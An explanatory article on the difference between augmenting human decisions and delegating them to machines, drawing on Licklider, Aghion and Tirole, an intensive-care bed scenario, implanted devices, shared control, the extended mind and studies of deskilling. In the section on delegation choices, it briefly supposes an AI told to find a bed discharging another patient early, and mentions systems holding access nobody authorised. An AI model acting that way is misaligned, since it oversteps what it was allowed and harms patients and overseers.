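# Human augmentation and the delegation of decisions to machines

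## What separates augmenting a person from delegating a decision?

Human augmentation is the use of a machine to extend what a person can perceive, work out or do, while that person still makes the decision. Hearing aids, spreadsheets and much artificial intelligence are examples. Delegation means giving a machine the power to decide what will be done. A thermostat has that power over a boiler, and a bank's software may have it over a loan application. One product often does both. A car augments its driver's senses when it warns about a cyclist, and it carries out a delegated decision when it brakes by itself.

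Delegation remains delegation even if a person can reverse the result later. If a machine refuses a loan, the loan officer did not make that decision, even if she can reopen it next week. Neither "delegation" nor "augmentation" implies approval, though some writers use "augmentation" as praise. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for workplace systems that meet six conditions, including a net gain after the cost of checking and repair, clear accountability, and a career path for junior staff. Those are sensible goals, but the distinction depends on who makes the decision, so a clumsy tool can still augment its user, and letting a machine decide is delegation however well it does so.

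A third idea, decision ownership, describes the person's role. People own a decision when they understand it, can change it, have time to do so and answer for it afterwards. A person can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers in healthcare, finance and management, describes finance staff who had to explain a system's decisions to customers and answer for them, although the system had the authority to decide. Clinicians in the same study kept both the final decision and the accountability.

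### Where the contrast comes from

The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider drew an early version of the contrast between augmentation and delegation in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He took the phrase "mechanically extended man" from an earlier writer, North, to describe people using older machinery. The operator supplied the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, while the equipment extended first the arm and then the eye. Licklider contrasted this with "humanly extended machines", systems that engineers had meant to automate completely, in which operators mostly did whatever the engineers had failed to automate. He wanted a partnership between these extremes, in which people would set the goals, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work that prepares for a decision.

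The evidence for this division of labour was a record Licklider kept of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments on speech intelligibility comparable, and then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. Licklider admitted that one subject was not much of a sample, but his record makes it plausible that a machine could do most of the work leading up to a decision and still leave the decision to the person.

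But Licklider also noticed in the same diary that his choice of what to attempt depended on how much clerical work it would take, to a degree he found embarrassing. If so, labour and choice were never fully separate, and a machine that makes some options easier to explore will affect which option a person takes.

Two years later, in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) gave augmentation its best-known definition, which was increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive a solution. The means included language, methods and training as well as physical devices, so the aim was to improve the trained person and the tools together. Engelbart's example was an architect working at a screen with a computer "clerk". The architect places walls and fixtures, and the clerk redraws the building and calculates that one window will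 throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect decides what to do about the window.

That case is easy because the clerk never proposes a building. Licklider had already considered a harder one, in which the person and the computer both recall relevant precedents, and the computer then suggests a course of action that matches the person's hunch. He expected the two contributions to blend so completely that no one could neatly separate them.

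### Four stages and a matter of degree

Looking at the stages of a decision partly separates augmentation from delegation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four classes of function that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. In air traffic control, for example, radar tracks the aircraft (acquisition) and software projects their paths and flags two that converge (analysis). A person or a machine then picks which aircraft should turn (selection), and the instruction goes out (implementation).

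Engineers had earlier ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. The four-stage model rates each stage separately, so a system has a profile of levels instead of a single one. A lift, for example, automates the action almost completely, but the passenger still picks the floor. A system can therefore be highly automated without people delegating the important decision to it. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what the human operator does and can add new coordination work.

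Newer work on AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) has similar findings. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguishes how much of a task the AI performs, how involved the person stays, and how much the AI directs the activity. Of participants' codable answers about agents in daily life and work, 66.2% described assistance or collaboration, 48.0% described the AI carrying things out on its own, and 25.6% described both. People who wanted both often pictured an agent doing long stretches of work while a person kept authority at consequential points.

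So augmentation shades into delegation as machines take on more stages, and more of each stage. The best candidate for a border between the two is the right to decide. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) holds that the allocation of decision rights determines whether AI augments a worker's judgement or replaces it. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) distinguishes authority, meaning which decisions an agent may make, from autonomy, meaning how independently it carries them out. Decision rights can change suddenly even where the machine's contribution grows gradually, as when software's proposals begin to take effect without a person's approval. But people with the right to decide don't always control the decision, so the allocation of rights doesn't fully separate augmentation from delegation.

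### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), a standard economic account of that gap, defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders formally control a board of directors, but top executives may dominate the board and then approve whatever their own divisions propose.

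The model behind this has a superior, who holds formal authority, and a subordinate, who looks for projects. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. An informed superior picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his interests fit hers. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. Before subtracting her cost of finding out, the superior can expect

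*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a busy superior is informed 20% of the time and her subordinate 90% of the time. She then makes the decision in 20% of cases, his proposal goes through in 72%, and there is no project in 8%. She keeps the right to overrule him throughout. When she is uninformed, approving his proposal is her best choice, because overruling it would risk picking something worse. Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgent decisions and the presence of several superiors. They mention outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the finished document before getting involved, and who by then usually have to accept it.

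The theory is about people, and part of it does not transfer to machines. One benefit of delegating to an employee is that he works harder to find things out once nobody can overrule him, but a machine has no such motive. The part about information seems to transfer well. One can replace α with the fit between the objective that designers built into a system and what the person in charge would want. When a machine has read every file and the person has read none, they are roughly like an informed subordinate and an uninformed superior. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) concludes that in management, a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval has substance only if the approver can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further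 checks, and actually override the recommendation or pass it upwards.

Two common labels for human oversight describe only formal authority. With a human in the loop, the machine waits until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person stops it. The second arrangement is delegation even when the machine is easy to stop, because its choice stands if the supervisor does nothing. Actual control can differ from formal authority, so a supervisor who watches one slow process with good information may have more control than an approver who must clear three hundred requests in a morning.

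The labels are also coarse. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) recommends attaching permissions to particular decisions and actions instead of using a single human-in-the-loop setting for a whole system. It also treats correctness and authority as separate questions, so a model with high confidence, or even the right answer, may still lack permission to make the decision.

### One bed, two patients

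Suppose a hospital has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it, Alma and Bruno. The doctor on duty has to choose between them. The hospital could give her any of four machines, each of which takes over one more stage of the decision than the last.

The simplest machine gathers blood pressure, oxygen levels and laboratory results and displays them on one screen. The doctor makes the decision. She understands the readings, can walk to either bedside, and will answer for her choice in the morning. The display could still mislead her by leaving something out, as a careless nurse's report could.

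Next, suppose a machine predicts that Alma has an 80% chance of surviving with the bed and 70% without it, while Bruno has 50% with it and 15% without. If the screen shows only the chances with the bed, Alma looks like the obvious choice. If it shows how much the bed would improve each patient's chances, Bruno does, because he gains 35 percentage points and Alma gains 10. Giving the bed to Bruno means 1.2 expected survivors out of two (0.50 + 0.70), against 0.95 for giving it to Alma (0.80 + 0.15). Neither screen shows a wrong number, but whoever designed it has already influenced the decision. The decision is still the doctor's as long as she knows which quantity she is looking at.

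The third machine recommends Bruno. Unlike a prediction, a recommendation expresses what ought to happen, and no survival figure implies that without a criterion. Saving the most lives favours Bruno here, but giving priority to whoever arrived first might favour Alma. Licklider assigned the choice of criterion to people, and people did choose this one, but they were software designers or a hospital committee some months earlier, and the doctor may never have met them. She keeps formal authority. The decision is also hers in practice if she can see that the system ranked the patients by added survival, has ten minutes to think, and can reject the ranking without a fight. If the screen shows only a name while four other emergencies are waiting, she will probably sign, which would be reasonable on Aghion and Tirole's account. Real authority then lies with the system and the people who set its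 criterion, though her signature makes her answerable for a choice she had little part in.

The fourth machine makes the assignment automatically, booking the bed and sending the porters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI systems might cause catastrophe, notes that permission to act directly can change the speed, scope and reversibility of consequences and removes a chance for review beforehand. If the doctor has no warning, she does not own the decision. The managers who bought the system own the policy of using it, but they did not know about Alma and Bruno.

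In an intermediate case, the software announces its choice and waits five minutes for the doctor to object. She has the full figures and nothing else to do, so she reads them, agrees and lets it run. The hospital has delegated the decision, since the machine's choice would take effect even if she did nothing, yet she meets every condition of ownership. Delegation therefore does not always end ownership, but it makes ownership depend on someone's attention, which is scarce late at night.

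Wu and colleagues offer a rough test for how much to hand over, based on whether a qualified person can check the output, whether someone can correct an error before it does serious harm, and how much is at stake. All three count against handing over the decision about the bed, because nobody can verify a survival estimate that night, moving a patient out again may come too late, and a life depends on the decision.

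### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

Neither Alma nor Bruno owned the decision at any step. This is separate from how much the machine did, and it is easy to overlook because discussions of "human control" often do not specify which human.

Conn (2017) opens *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* by observing that most people let a navigation app choose the route to a new place but would not want a car to choose the destination. Both choices concern the person's own trip, and someone who gets a bad route from the app mostly loses their own time. Conn then asks whether weapons should choose whom to kill. In that case, the people who bear the result have not delegated anything. The doctor's decision about the bed falls between these cases. Her job gives her the authority to decide on behalf of patients who did not choose her, but her right to make the decision does not imply a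 right to delegate it.

High stakes alone do not determine whether handing a decision to a machine counts as augmentation or delegation. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores an AI agent that would act as a patient's proxy in advance care planning, in which people settle what treatment they want in case they later cannot say. Few decisions are graver, yet this one still concerns the person who hands it over. According to the paper, human proxies often reinterpret or override a patient's wishes under stress, so choosing a person over the machine does not guarantee that those wishes are followed. Many cases are mixed. For example, a passenger who lets a car drive itself delegates a decision about her own safety and the safety of everyone crossing the road.

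### Which decisions did anyone choose to delegate?

Conn's article discusses one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines for beneficial AI. It says that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, told Conn that it was unclear what violating this principle would mean, because people build and switch on every AI system, and so have in some sense delegated every decision it makes. He gave the example of a walking robot. The person controlling it doesn't pick where each foot lands, but has accepted that the machine will. Greene thinks the practical question is which decisions people consciously choose to hand over.

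This helpfully corrects the idea that machine decisions are inherently suspect, but it relies heavily on the phrase "in some sense". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats delegation as only one way a system can cause serious consequences. A system may also have technical access beyond what anyone authorised, or may influence the person who holds the right to decide. If we say that humans delegated the unauthorised access too, because they supplied it, then "delegated" covers even what the owners expressly forbade and no longer refers to a choice that anybody made.

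Nobody at the hospital with the recommending machine decided that software should allocate beds. The hospital bought the machine for advice, but as the nights got busier, the doctor began simply signing off on its recommendations. Greene's remark about conscious choice fits this case better than the claim that all machine decisions are delegated ones. He said that people do not mind machines making decisions, but "we want to have decided that they are the ones making those decisions." The hospital fails that standard, even though a human approved every assignment.

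Greene worried about machines that behave in flexible, open-ended ways. When you tell an employee to solve a problem, you don't add that he mustn't murder anyone or spend all the company's money on it. Greene asked how you could delegate anything to such a machine without delegating everything. A footstep has a narrow range of outcomes, which the controller can accept in advance. But a capable enough system told to find Bruno a bed might discharge a third patient early, and nobody at the hospital had considered whether to delegate that decision.

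## When a machine is part of the body, who is acting?

When a machine is worn on the body or implanted in it, a decision can take effect almost immediately. The doctor choosing between Alma and Bruno could read the recommendation before anything happened, but someone with an implanted defibrillator, which shocks a dangerously fast heart back into rhythm, may be unconscious when it fires. Many other devices attached to the body decide very little, so attachment alone doesn't tell us who is acting. It helps to look at what each device decides without its wearer.

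| Device | What it senses | What it settles by itself | How fast | What the wearer can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered prosthetic hand with slip control | Muscle signals in the forearm, and slipping at the fingers | How much harder to grip | About as fast as an intact hand | The grip, by opening the hand |
| Camera-guided arm exoskeleton | Brain and eye signals, and where the cup is | The path of each movement | A step starts in about 2 seconds | The next step, by not starting it |
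| Brain-computer interface with an AI copilot | Brain signals, and a camera's view of the table | When and how to grasp | Under a second to spot an object | The target, by steering elsewhere |
| Automated insulin delivery | Glucose under the skin | The dose between meals | Typically every 5 minutes | Later doses, but not insulin already in the body |
| Adaptive deep brain stimulation | Electrical rhythms in the brain | The strength of the current | Seconds or longer, depending on the mode | Usually the whole therapy, by switching it off |
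| Implanted defibrillator | The heart's electrical rhythm | Whether to shock | Usually within seconds | Very little at the time; on most models a magnet suspends shocks |

### From a reflex to a shock

Commercial prosthetic hands typically read only one or two electrodes on the forearm, according to *Autonomous slip control inspired by human physiology for improved shared control strategy*, so users have to switch grips with awkward signals such as tensing two muscles at once. Users also get little sense of touch and often judge their grip by watching and listening. One remedy is a hand that tightens by itself when an object starts to slip. *Biomimetic Strategies of Slip Sensing, Perception, and Protection in Prosthetic Hand Grasp* tested a hand that signalled slip through the skin so that users could tighten their grip themselves, both with and without an automatic reflex. With the reflex,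 the hand responded about as fast as an intact hand, and the object slipped about as far.

The user decided to hold the cup, and this reflex helps carry out that decision. It doesn't seem to take a decision away from anyone, since people with biological hands don't decide to tighten their grip either, at least in the first instant.

An exoskeleton can take over much more of the movement. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, seven able-bodied volunteers drank from a cup while the exoskeleton moved their arm. They used brain and eye signals to start each step (reaching, grasping, drinking, moving back and releasing), and the exoskeleton then carried it out. Starting a step took 2.12 seconds on average. The volunteers chose when to drink but not the path of the cup. The experiment shows that the method is feasible, but not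 how well it would work for people with paralysis.

Automated insulin delivery takes over a task that people with diabetes otherwise do deliberately, working out their own doses many times a day. With most current systems, the wearer still reports meals and can give extra insulin or return to manual dosing, while the software adjusts the supply in between. She delegates the individual doses but keeps control of the arrangement, although she may be asleep when a third of the doses are given.

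Adaptive deep brain stimulation is harder for a patient to supervise. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease by sending current through electrodes in the brain, and the adaptive version varies the current with the strength of a brain rhythm called beta, which falls when medication takes effect and rises as it wears off. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* describes a fast mode intended to shorten long bursts of beta activity and a slow mode that follows the medication cycle. Clinicians set the thresholds for adjusting the current. Patients don't approve each adjustment, and probably couldn't, since they don't know their own beta power from one second to the next.

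Patients can judge the results, however. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* followed eight patients at home through two weeks of continuous stimulation and two weeks of adaptive stimulation. Overall well-being improved with adaptive stimulation, and six chose to stay on it. The patients knew which kind they were getting, so some of the improvement may have come from expectation. Electrical artefacts in the device's readings also sometimes made it adapt wrongly, which an individual patient would struggle to recognise. The wider evidence is promising but limited. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies that suggested motor symptoms were about 34% better than with continuous stimulation, but each study had fewer than 15 patients.

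An implanted defibrillator leaves its wearer the least to decide, because she may black out within seconds if her heart stops pumping properly. She accepted its general policy when she agreed to the implant, and she can ask a doctor to reprogram it or switch it off. But she has no time to change a particular shock, so that decision isn't hers. Sometimes the device misclassifies a harmless fast rhythm as dangerous and shocks her while she is wide awake, and she learns of the decision when she feels the shock.

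### Mixing two commands

In the devices above, person and machine mostly settle different things. In shared control, they settle the same thing together, because the system combines a person's command and a machine's command into one action. The usual formula is

*u* = (1 − α)*h* + α*m*,

where *h* is the person's command, *m* is the machine's, *u* is what the device actually does, and α is the machine's weight. At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the machine does. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) describes linear blending of this kind as a de facto standard, widely used in assistive wheelchairs.

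Suppose a wheelchair user steers 20 degrees left while the machine steers 10 degrees right. Counting left as positive, if the machine's weight α is 0.25, the combined angle is 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 10 = 12.5, so the chair turns 12.5 degrees left. If α is 0.75, the combined angle is 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5, so the chair turns 2.5 degrees right. At α = 2/3, the two commands cancel and the chair goes straight.

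If a person steers left around a lamp post and the machine steers right, averaging their commands can send them straight into it, although either command alone would have missed it. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) makes the general point that a blended action may be worse than following either side.

The example also shows that α is a poor measure of who is in control. At α = 0.6 the machine has more weight than the person, yet the chair still turns 2 degrees left. If the machine had steered 40 degrees right instead of 10, the chair would have started turning right once α passed 1/3, when the person still had almost two thirds of the weight.

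How the system chooses α matters more, especially when person and machine disagree. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) cautions that the formula is deceptively simple, because the right weight depends on the task, the user's skill, intentions and preferences, and the machine's own uncertainty. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), Belsare, Karimi and colleagues raised α as their robot arm became more confident about which object the user was reaching for. Its confidence depended on how well the user's command agreed with a path to the object (weighted 0.3) and how close the hand was to it (weighted 0.7). The robot can therefore be fairly confident about the wrong object when the hand passes close to it, even while the user is steering away.

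Belsare and colleagues capped α at 0.8 so that the user always kept some control. The cap is sensible, but it guarantees less control than it may seem to. In the wheelchair example, the chair turns 4 degrees right when α is 0.8, and the user would have to steer more than 40 degrees left to make it go left.

Other designs give the person more control when the person and the machine disagree. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it works, gives the person's command more weight when it diverges from the robot's, when the robot is uncertain, or when the person pushes hard. *Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) describes a robot arm that two people with tetraplegia controlled through electrodes implanted in their brains. Each user had a minimum share of control, and a large conflict with the machine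 raised that share so that the user could break away.

The mobile robot in *Intelligent Control System for Brain-Controlled Mobile Robot Using Self-Learning Neuro-Fuzzy Approach* follows the opposite rule. It obeys its user's mental commands until the system detects a need for help, then interrupts those commands and drives itself. That may be the right rule at the top of a staircase, but it lets the machine decide when to take control from the person, which is a major decision to delegate even if it rarely happens.

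### A copilot for brain signals

A brain-computer interface turns measurements of brain activity into commands for a device. Even without a copilot, its software has to infer what the user is trying to do. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* (Willsey, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a person with paralysis who flew a virtual quadcopter using software that decoded finger movements and interpreted them as commands.

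In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at UCLA describe a system that read brain signals through a cap, without surgery, while an AI copilot helped by inferring what the user was aiming for. Three of the four participants had no motor impairment, and one was paralysed from the waist down. They moved a cursor to eight targets, holding it on each for half a second, and used a robot arm to move four blocks to marked positions.

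UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that all four participants were significantly faster with the copilot. The paralysed participant moved the four blocks in about six and a half minutes with it and could not complete the task without it. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, reports that the rate of hitting cursor targets rose 2.1-fold for the participants without impairments and 3.9-fold for the paralysed participant, who had a 93% success rate on the four-block task.

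The study's supplementary data are more mixed. In a shorter task with a single block, the participants together succeeded in 73 of 112 trials with the copilot and 25 of 112 without it. The paralysed participant went from 0 successes in 32 trials to 10 in 32, a real gain but far below 93%. One likely reason is that users could correct mistakes during the four-block task, whereas a single-block trial ended as soon as they put the block down anywhere. The gains were also measured only in people whose brain signals the system could already read. The researchers tested the decoder with two other people with spinal cord injuries for a day, but did not continue because it performed poorly on their attempted leg movements.

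The participant steered the arm across the table. Once it came within 2.54 centimetres of the centre of an available block or target, it picked up or put down the block automatically. The participant chose the block, and the machine determined when and how to grasp it. This worked well on a table where neighbouring blocks were at least 12 centimetres apart, although the arm once picked up the wrong block under a slightly different rule used in some early trials. In a kitchen drawer, where a knife may lie an inch from a spoon, the same automatic grasp would often determine which object the person got.

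### Feeling in control

When people act, they usually feel that they are causing what happens. This feeling, called the sense of agency, can differ from actual control. Someone may feel that she moved an arm that software mostly steered, or that a sluggish prosthesis is moving on its own when it is following her muscles exactly.

The evidence on how users feel is less direct than the evidence on speed. Muelling and colleagues found that assistance made tasks seem less difficult to their two users. Belsare and colleagues had 18 people test a robot arm without knowing which mode they were using. Most preferred the new system's help when the robot had no reliable list of the objects they might want. A rival system's help caused a lot of frustration when its list was wrong or incomplete. People may accept a good deal of machine control if it serves the goal they already have, but preferring help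 is different from feeling that one performed the action oneself.

*Examining the physical and psychological effects of combining multimodal feedback* comes closer to the question by asking users of a prosthetic hand about embodiment, which is roughly whether the device feels like part of their body. It divided 28 people without limb differences into four groups to compare continuous control with discrete control, and feedback about the hand's position and force with no feedback. Ten people with limb differences were interviewed after using only the version with continuous control and feedback. Their answers can describe what using that hand is like, but because they didn't try another version, their answers can't show which feature produced the feeling of embodiment.

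Better measurements still wouldn't settle who decides, because a copilot that smoothly corrects every movement might increase a user's sense of agency while reducing her control.

### The extended mind

Perhaps it is a mistake to treat the device and the person as separate. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking can happen partly outside the head. One of their examples was the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to select the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagined a player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They asked why rotation with the button should not count as part of the player's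 thinking if rotation by the implant does.

Clark and Chalmers argued that if something outside the head works in a way people would readily call thinking if it happened inside, then it is part of the thinking. This became known as the parity principle. They extended the idea to beliefs with the story of Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to remember in a notebook. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks it up. Clark and Chalmers claimed that Otto believed the museum was there before he looked, just as Inga did before she thought about it.

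They did not claim this for every notebook. Otto's has four relevant features: he uses it consistently, can easily get at the information, automatically accepts what he finds, and consciously accepted the information when he wrote it down. They were less sure that the last feature was necessary.

Many philosophers remain unconvinced. Brie Gertler calls the claim about beliefs the more contentious part of the argument. A rival view, embedded cognition, accepts that people rely heavily on their surroundings but, as *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains, denies that those surroundings are part of the mind. On this view, Otto has a poor memory and uses a notebook to make up for it. Some critics add that marks on paper mean something only because people interpret them, whereas brain states have meaning of their own. Others point out that Otto has to look at the page, while Inga simply remembers.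 Clark and Chalmers replied that this last objection assumes what it needs to prove, because if Otto and the notebook form one system, then information passing between them is moving within his mind.

The same complaint applies to the parity principle. Someone who thinks minds stop at the skull could reverse it and hold that if a process would not count as mental outside the head, putting it inside makes no difference. The Tetris implant would then not be part of the player's thinking either. Choosing between the two principles seems to require already knowing whether minds extend beyond the skull.

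### Does the implant's choice become the wearer's?

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, it doesn't follow that a defibrillator's shock is its wearer's decision. Otto's notebook gives him the museum's address, and he then decides to go there. The defibrillator gives its wearer no information to act on. The parity principle supports the same conclusion, because if a part of her own body had corrected her heart rhythm, nobody would say she had decided to correct it. People's bodies do many things without a decision, such as tightening their grip on a slipping cup. A device can therefore become part of someone's body, or even of her mind, without what it does becoming her decision.

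The insulin pump is harder to classify. Its wearer relies on it constantly and accepts its doses without checking each one, much as Otto accepts his notebook. But she consciously endorsed only a way of setting doses, not tonight's dose, which did not exist until the software calculated it. It makes sense to call the policy hers and the dose delegated. If she watches the readings and could step in, the dose may be hers as well, for the same reason as with the doctor who had five minutes to object.

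The extended mind argument matters more for what other people may do to the device. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person, and *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* examines what their thesis implies for legal protection of the mind. Clark and Chalmers also left open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook. This is a practical question for implants whose makers can change the software. The law can strongly protect against tampering and assign responsibility for harm without treating every output as the wearer's choice.

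The comparison with Otto fits generative AI even less well. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that building "hybrid thinking systems" is part of human nature, and that recognising this should change how people think about the threats and promises of AI. This usefully corrects the idea that an unaided mind is the natural standard. But Otto's notebook contains what he wrote in it, while a chatbot produces sentences that its user has never seen, let alone endorsed. The Tetris button is a better model for the chatbot than the notebook is, because a chatbot may be part of how someone thinks without its output being what she believes.

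Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for cases between creating something intentionally and extending one's thinking with a tool. Suppose, for example, that a speech implant includes a language model. A man who cannot speak tries to tell his sister "I'm tired", and the implant proposes "I'm tired of all this, please go home." He may recognise that as what he meant, or accept it because composing another sentence would take him a minute. His sister will hear the same words either way. He can reject the sentence if the implant shows it to him and waits, but if the implant speaks as soon as the model's confidence is high enough, he has delegated what he says to her.

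## What are the costs of extending human abilities?

Extending an ability can have costs even when the person delegates no decisions. A man who checks every sentence his speech implant proposes before the implant speaks it may still get worse at composing sentences of his own, and the company that made the implant may close. His sister, who has no trouble speaking, may feel she needs an implant too once her colleagues sound cleverer with theirs.

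### Doctors before and after AI

Deskilling is the loss of an ability that comes from letting a machine do the work. It can happen even when the machine makes no decisions. In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still decides what each spot is and whether to remove it.

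Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such an AI system in late 2021. The centres then used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors had got used to it. In roughly the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, when working without AI, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

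In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was better than the 22.4% they found without it, but no better than the 28.4% found before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may have looked good in earlier randomised trials partly because doctors in the comparison groups had got worse at finding adenomas. A meta-analysis of 20 such trials had put the benefit of AI at 8.1 percentage points.

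The study's weak point is that its before-and-after comparison was not randomised. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have spent less time on each examination, but the researchers had no data on examination times, so they couldn't check. Haste would lower detection both with and without AI, so it fits the 25.3% detection rate with AI about as well as deskilling does. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

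Budzyń and colleagues argue that a general drift over time is unlikely, because the skills of such experienced doctors wouldn't change much in a few months. But the same reasoning also makes rapid deskilling surprising. The doctors may have lost attention more than ability, and the researchers suggest that people used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. If so, reminding doctors which days are AI-free might help more than retraining them.

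Even if the deskilling is real, clinics shouldn't necessarily switch the AI off. Suppose that AI raises detection by the full 8.1 points, from 28.4% to 36.5%, and that unaided detection falls to 22.4%. If the AI is running for a share *p* of colonoscopies, the overall detection rate is

36.5*p* + 22.4(1 − *p*),

which is higher than the original 28.4% as long as *p* is above about 0.43. But if detection with AI is only 25.3%, as it was in Poland, the clinic does worse than before however often it uses the AI.

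### Learning with a machine's help

Unlike the Polish doctors, who already had a skill to lose, learners who rely on AI may never acquire one. The experiments on learners are also stronger. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) describes a trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Teachers reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam without help. Only the practice differed between classes. Some classes used their notes and textbooks, some used a chat interface much like ChatGPT ("GPT Base"), and some used "GPT Tutor", which had the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

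During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with only books, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the students with books, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as them. The students with books averaged 32 marks out of 100 in the exam, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, so the 17% loss was only about five marks. The GPT Base students didn't think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students thought they had done better than they had. People who use AI to study may therefore not notice a loss in time to do anything about it.

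After comparing problems that GPT Base often got wrong with problems it usually got right, Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main trouble was that students used it as a crutch. Its errors may also have misled students, since it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for one. The trial is good evidence that this kind of help can reduce learning, but it doesn't show how long the effect lasts, because the exam came in the same session as the practice. GPT Tutor also differed from GPT Base in two ways, the hints and the correct solutions, so it is unclear how much each protected the students.

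Similar things happen to working adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two tasks using a programming library none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reported average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, but the gap in the paper is 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes asking the assistant questions.

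The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining mistakes in code. This is a problem because checking a machine's code for mistakes is one of the main jobs left to the programmer. Someone who approves code she can't debug keeps the right to decide but loses some of the understanding that ownership requires, even if she always considers the machine's advice critically.

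Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant, and found large differences.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
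| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the two who scored 86% may simply have been good programmers. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, and the researchers had told everyone to finish as fast as possible, which may have encouraged copying. (Employers do that too, of course.)

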